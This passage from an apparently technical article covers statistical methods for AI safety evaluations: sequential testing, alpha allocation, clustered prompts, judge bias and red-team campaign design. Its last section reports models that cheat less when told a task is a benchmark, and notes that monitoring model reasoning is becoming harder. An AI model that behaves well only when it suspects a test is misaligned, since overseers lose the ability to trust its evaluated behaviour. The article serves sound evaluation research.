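The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not carry over as easily. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (de Heide, 2026) gives a counterexample with two true nulls whose p-values are independent at every fixed time and individually valid at any stopping time. At a 5% limit, the first hypothesis has a 2.5% chance of a p-value of 0.025 at the first look. The second has the same chance at the second look, but never in a run where the first hypothesis already had such a p-value. At the third look, each has a small chance of reaching 0.05. A team that stops at the first rejection makes a false finding in 5% of runs from the first two looks alone, and the runs in which both p-values reach 0.05 together at the third look raise the total to 5.06%. The excess is negligible in practice, but it shows that independence at each look does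 not guarantee the limit when one stopping rule depends on several benchmarks.

The closed version of Benjamini-Yekutieli also suits teams that publish as they go. De Heide shows that if p-values never rise, any set of findings the procedure certifies stays certified. The procedure also limits the expected value of the highest share of false findings reached at any time, so the limit still applies if a team publishes at an unlucky moment.

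### One common stop or several?

If each benchmark has its own prompts, the team can stop each one separately and skip its remaining prompts. If the team scores the same responses for every kind of harm, dropping one benchmark saves only its grading, and stopping them all together is simpler.

Stopping all the tests at once can leave some claims unproven. Suppose the team in the example ends the whole evaluation at the first look because two benchmarks have succeeded. The weapons benchmark has then had only its interim test, with a threshold of 0.0015. Although no more data will come, the team may not give that benchmark the remaining alpha, because the results caused the stop. If the tests have to stop together, the plan can tie the stop to the claim that matters most, or to all the claims together.

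When a team stops one benchmark for futility, it cannot pass that benchmark's alpha to the others, because that would give it a second try at the same level. Only a rejection releases alpha. In Kluge and Brannath's version of the algorithm, the dropped benchmark keeps its local alpha and its last p-value, so it can still succeed later without new data if another rejection raises its threshold far enough.

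*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) presents a sequential Holm procedure that limits both the chance of any false claim and the chance of missing any real effect. Testing on each benchmark can stop with a finding of either success or failure. In simulations, the procedure needed fewer observations on average than both Holm's fixed-sample test and earlier sequential procedures.

E-values need extra care when several tests stop at the same time. Suppose two graders score the same 1,000 responses, one for harmful content and the other, more slowly, for leaks of private data. If harmful responses also tend to leak data, the team can use the finished harm scores to help predict the remaining privacy scores. It could then stop while the privacy e-value is high, just before results that would probably lower it, and the average e-value at such stops can exceed 1 even if the null is true.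 Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, identify this problem and a condition that rules it out: given the next prompt, the new responses must be independent of everything the team has already seen. Grading every response for all behaviours before moving on to the next prompt is usually enough. Comparing several filters with one shared unfiltered model doesn't cause the problem either, as de Heide proves for a simple statistical model with normal outcomes. Sequential p-values avoid the problem because they remain valid whatever the team knew when it stopped.

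### Which hypotheses should get the most alpha?

Suppose the developer will release the model only if it improves on cyberattacks. The other claims are then worthless without that one, so the plan should start with all of alpha on cyberattacks and pass it to the other claims after a success. Spiers, Grayling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* that this can only help, since giving any alpha to the other claims at the start would reduce the chance of success on cyberattacks.

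For the remaining choices, they ask a trial's planners to put a value on every possible set of successes. Writing $\psi(R)$ for the value of rejecting exactly the set $R$, they search for the graph with the highest expected gain,

$$\sum_R \psi(R)\,\Pr(\text{the procedure rejects exactly } R).$$

The probabilities come from simulations based on the effects that the planners expect. Spiers and colleagues compared the best graph with simpler plans in several drug trials:

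- With two patient populations and six hypotheses, the best graph achieved 81.4% of the maximum gain, a fixed sequence 77.8% and Holm's procedure 77.0%.
- With two doses, each tested on two outcomes, the best graph needed 1,080 participants to reach its target, Holm's procedure 1,086 and the best fixed sequence 1,200.
- With two compulsory outcomes and three optional ones, the best graph achieved 77.4% and Holm's procedure, applied to the optional outcomes, 77.0%.

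Holm's procedure comes close to the best plan in two of the three, which makes it a reasonable default for benchmarks of similar importance. A fixed sequence is riskier because it depends on guessing which effects are largest. In another example, with one main hypothesis and three secondary ones, the fixed sequence was the best plan when the guesses were exactly right (80.3% against 79.6% for a graph that spread its alpha more widely). When Spiers and colleagues allowed for realistic uncertainty about the secondary effects, the fixed sequence fell to 74.2%, below the other graph's 75.9%. They treated the errors in the guesses as independent, which probably exaggerates the benefit of spreading alpha, since a treatment that works on one measure tends to work on related ones. Evaluators of a new safety intervention rarely know in advance which benchmark will improve most, so they have more reason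 than most to avoid a strict order.

Any of these graphs limits the family-wise error rate, even if the guesses behind it were wrong, but only if the team fixes it before the first look. Software can help show that the team followed it. Le and colleagues' program, graphMTP, locks the graph and schedule and records the local alpha, threshold and p-value of every comparison. A log of only the final thresholds would omit the steps that led to them. In one of their examples, a hypothesis has a p-value of 0.008 at the second look and misses its threshold of 0.0023. It then receives alpha from another hypothesis, which raises the threshold to 0.0061, but the same p-value is still too high. At the third look, its p-value of 0.02 passes the new final threshold of 0.023. It would not have passed with its original alpha of 0.0125.

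The program accepts only looks whose sample sizes match the schedule, so a team whose run stopped at 610 prompts instead of 750 could not enter the result. Another free R package, graphicalMCP, takes the information fractions as input and lets users choose whether earlier looks count, so it is more practical for an evaluation that may be interrupted.

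## Which errors can these procedures not control?

Every procedure described so far assumes that each p-value or e-value is valid for its own test, and none can correct one that is not. These values can be invalid if responses depend on one another or the model changes during the evaluation. Even a valid p-value can mislead if the grader favours one arm or the prompts have little to do with the harm that matters.

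### Ten answers to the same prompt

Suppose evaluators have only 100 harmful prompts per arm and sample ten responses to each to reach 1,000. Some prompts nearly always produce a harmful response and others almost never do, so responses to the same prompt tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With $m$ responses per prompt, this dependence multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect,

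$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,000 responses carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. Sampling more responses to the same prompts adds little, because 100 prompts with this correlation can never give more information than 200 independent responses. One response to each of 1,000 prompts would give as much information as 1,000 independent responses.

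*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the true standard error as the ordinary one multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Here that square root is 2.35, so the ordinary formula makes z 2.35 times too large, and a single test at 1.96 has a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 2.5%. Alpha-spending doesn't prevent this. If the intervention has no effect, z should cross the first O'Brien-Fleming-like boundary of 4.33 about seven times in a million, but the inflated z crosses it about 3% of the time, so the first look alone uses more than the whole alpha.

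Real evaluations can have lower correlations and still have effective samples far smaller than their number of responses. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, $\rho$ was 0.258, but each prompt had 20 answers, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Gemini models for sycophancy with 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. These were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The problem disappears when prompts hardly ever repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no difference between ordinary and corrected standard errors in human votes on pairs of models.

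A cluster-robust standard error corrects for dependence by measuring how much results vary from prompt to prompt instead of from response to response. Evaluators also need it to find the information fraction. Suppose they go through the same 100 prompts ten times, collecting one response to each prompt per pass:

| Passes | Share of responses collected | Independent responses they are worth | True information fraction |
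|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 20% | 133 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 50% | 167 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 100% | 182 | 1 |

An evaluator who counts responses would set $t = 0.5$ for a first look after five passes and require a z of 2.96, but the true information fraction gives a boundary of 2.07. If z itself is correct, this mistake mainly delays stopping. Evaluators can avoid it by computing $t$ as the squared ratio of the planned final standard error to the current one.

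A paired design, which sends the same prompts to both models, can use the dependence to make the comparison more precise. The evaluators calculate the change in the harmful response rate for each prompt and test the 100 changes, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. In the best case, where retraining shifts the rate equally on every prompt, ten responses to each of 100 prompts give as precise an estimate as 2,000 independent responses per arm. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct it in the wrong direction.

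### A thousand prompts from ten templates

Different prompts can also depend on each other if they come from a few templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 school maths problems from a benchmark that contains many variants of each template. The score's standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

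Cluster-robust methods work poorly with so few groups. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%. The same approach gave 53% coverage for 40 software tasks from two code repositories, and 0% for 40 tasks from one repository, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Early looks have the same weakness. If evaluators finish all ten responses to one prompt before starting the next, a look after 250 responses covers only 25 prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends applying a finite-sample correction and reporting the number of groups, but taking the first look later is safer still.

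Qiu estimated the correlation from a pilot on 15 other questions and widened the intervals accordingly. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on single attempts. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, however, coverage was only 76% with ten templates. The same problem may affect safety evaluations that count a prompt as unsafe if any of several attempts succeeds.

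The specimen plan avoids most of these problems by drawing prompts at random from a pool and taking one response to each, but its result applies only to that pool. If ten templates produced the whole pool, random draws cannot show how the model would respond to prompts from an eleventh.

### When something changes during the run

Random prompt order keeps the topics from changing systematically during a run, but the prompts tested before the first look can still, by chance, mostly concern one kind of harm. Evaluators can prevent this by giving each batch the same mix of topics as the pool.

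The model or the judge may also change during an evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) excluded proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Suppose evaluators test the original model, the provider updates the judge, and the evaluators then test the retrained model. If the old judge flags 10% of responses and the updated one flags 7%, the expected counts in 1,000 responses from each model are 100 and 70, even if retraining had no effect. The z statistic is 2.4, which is enough to claim success.

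Alternating prompts between the two models protects against an update that affects both arms, because an update halfway through would then give about 85 flagged responses in each. It doesn't help if the update affects only one arm, as when a provider changes the model behind the filter but not the unfiltered version. Frozen checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model weights, rule that out, but evaluators can't save them for a model they reach only through a provider's interface.

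Repeated control items can reveal some changes to the judge or the tested model during an evaluation. Evaluators can store 200 responses and have the judge regrade them at every look. If the judge normally repeats its verdicts and an update changes 3% of them, the chance of seeing no change is about 0.2%. Detecting a change in the tested model is harder because its responses vary anyway. With 200 control prompts before and after the change, evaluators have only a 19% chance of detecting a fall in the measured rate from 10% to 7%. If they find a change, they can compare the arms separately before and after it, but a small change may still go undetected.

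### Attackers who learn

Human attackers, and programs that search for prompts to defeat a safeguard, use each failure to improve the next attempt. If the same team attacks the original model and then the retrained one, the retrained model faces more skilled attackers. Comparing the average attack success rates doesn't account for this, because the averages depend on how much the attackers have learned. The e-value audits described earlier remain valid when attackers learn, because their null hypothesis covers every type of input.

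*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the unit of observation should be the whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. Another trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. To compare two models, evaluators can randomly assign each new attacker to one of them.

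Campaigns provide few observations, but each can be very informative. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a campaign informative. To estimate these rates, evaluators need control models, including one known to have the dangerous capability. Even then, the result applies only to attackers like those they recruited, and someone may invent a better method after release.

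### How much can a run without failures prove?

Kaur applies the same reasoning to fixed sets of prompts. Her question is how far a run with no harmful responses should shift the odds from an unacceptable harm rate $p$ towards an acceptable one, which she usually sets at half of $p$. After $n$ independent prompts, the odds that the rate is unacceptable are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

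The table gives the number of prompts that a model must pass without a single failure.

| Shift in the odds towards safety | $p$ = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is therefore large enough for a clean run to shift the odds tenfold if the unacceptable rate is 1%. If that rate is 0.1%, a clean run multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of a rate of 1 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other evidence, though she doesn't claim to know which harms these are.

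The exact numbers depend on the choice of half as the acceptable rate. If the acceptable rate is instead close to zero, a tenfold shift at 1% requires about 230 prompts rather than 458. The requirement changes by a factor of two at most, so Kaur's conclusion about very rare harms holds.

She also compares a run with no failures to a run with one. For 520 prompts, the clean run is stronger evidence of safety if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, a run with one failure is also evidence of safety, because the unacceptable rate would produce more than one failure on average.

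Comparing two models takes more data than testing one model and finding no harmful responses. Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall in the harmful response rate from 1% to 0.5% at the 5% significance level. Power ranged from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per arm. These figures reflect the suites' sample sizes at an assumed harm rate and do not rank the suites, one of which measures refusals of harmless requests.

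All of Kaur's calculations assume that trials are independent, and developers rarely publish enough to check this. Anthropic reported that, for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Among nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with information about dependence between trials.

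### A judge that errs more for one model

Evaluators can satisfy every sampling assumption and still reach a false conclusion if the judge is biased. Let $q_1$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and $q_0$ the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the judge reports

$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful responses and passes 95% of safe ones. True rates of 10% and 6% then appear as 12.5% and 9.5%, so the four-point improvement shrinks to three points, which reduces power. If retraining had no effect, both models would have the same measured rate, so these errors would not create false positives in the comparison between models.

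False positives arise when the judge treats the two models differently. Suppose retraining leaves the true harm rate at 10% but teaches the model to begin its answers with an apology, and the judge now flags only half of its harmful responses. The reported rates are again 12.5% and 9.5%. With 1,000 prompts per arm, z is about 2.1, and with 10,000 it is 6.8, so more data strengthens the apparent evidence for a false conclusion. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

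*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a Mistral judge scored it 12.7 points lower (95% interval −17.3 to −7.9). The questions tested knowledge, not safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

#### Can human labels correct the judge?

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people grade a sample, estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from it, and solving the equation above for $\theta$. Fiedler's results show that the sample must include responses from both models. When he used one set of error rates for both, the estimated difference in biology was −33 points, while the true difference was +4.8. A method that calibrated the judge separately for each model got the sign right but estimated +14.9 points, with an interval that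 excluded the true value. The judge was little better than chance on Gemma's answers, and no correction can recover much from such inaccurate verdicts.

Running the same judge many times can add little information, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Choosing a judge from an unrelated model family may help, since *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest when a model grades safety-filtered versions of itself.

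In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful during simulated attacks, and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. Other safety judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The test is harsh because it includes only responses that one judge had already flagged, many from attacks that try thousands of variations. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted as a success without producing any harmful response.

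People checked only flagged responses, so their labels cannot be used to estimate how many harmful responses the first judge missed. Evaluators need that estimate too, so human graders should re-score random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses from each arm, without knowing which model wrote them. In the apology example, 200 unflagged responses per arm would include about 11 harmful responses that the judge missed from the retrained model and 5 from the original. That difference would be a reason to grade more responses by hand, but not yet proof of bias. Re-scoring cannot settle the result if careful human graders disagree about what counts as harmful.

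### Measuring the wrong thing

These procedures cannot correct a definition of harm that ignores severity, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose retraining cuts harmful responses from 100 to 60 but raises from two to eight the number that could help someone kill people. The z statistic is still 3.30, because it counts all harmful responses equally. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

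They also found that 81% of benchmarks tested only known risks with predefined triggers. Correcting for multiple tests across a family of 20 benchmarks does not protect a developer against a harm that none of them covers. Reading a sample of the items and responses catches some mismatches, such as the factual questions in Gringras's "sycophancy" benchmark or the effect of answer format on his scores. Open-ended searches for side effects catch others, but neither method can show that the list of harms is complete.

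An evaluation with a good measure may still use the wrong prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity scale, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and only 0.057 with the queries. Most real users are not trying to cause harm, which weakens this evidence, and the benchmarks may resemble real attacks much more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

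A test resembles deployment more closely when it uses fresh prompts from actual use and weights them by how common each type is. Yu and colleagues show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the frequency of each kind of request is included. But the weights go out of date when those frequencies change.

### Models that suspect a test

Retraining may also teach a model to behave well only when the situation looks like a test. Evaluators can try to catch this by monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

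A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself change its score, so evaluators need to know how that suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this effect directly on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

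Evaluators of a safety intervention could add a sentence saying that the model is being tested to a random half of the prompts in both arms. If retraining lowers harmful responses only when the sentence is present, the improvement probably depends on the model recognising that it is in a test. Detecting that difference takes about four times as many prompts as detecting an overall improvement of the same size. Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise by using prompts copied from real use, without the usual signs of a benchmark. If the model still recognises every test, its harmful response rate will be equally low with and without the sentence, and the test data will not show how it behaves outside tests.
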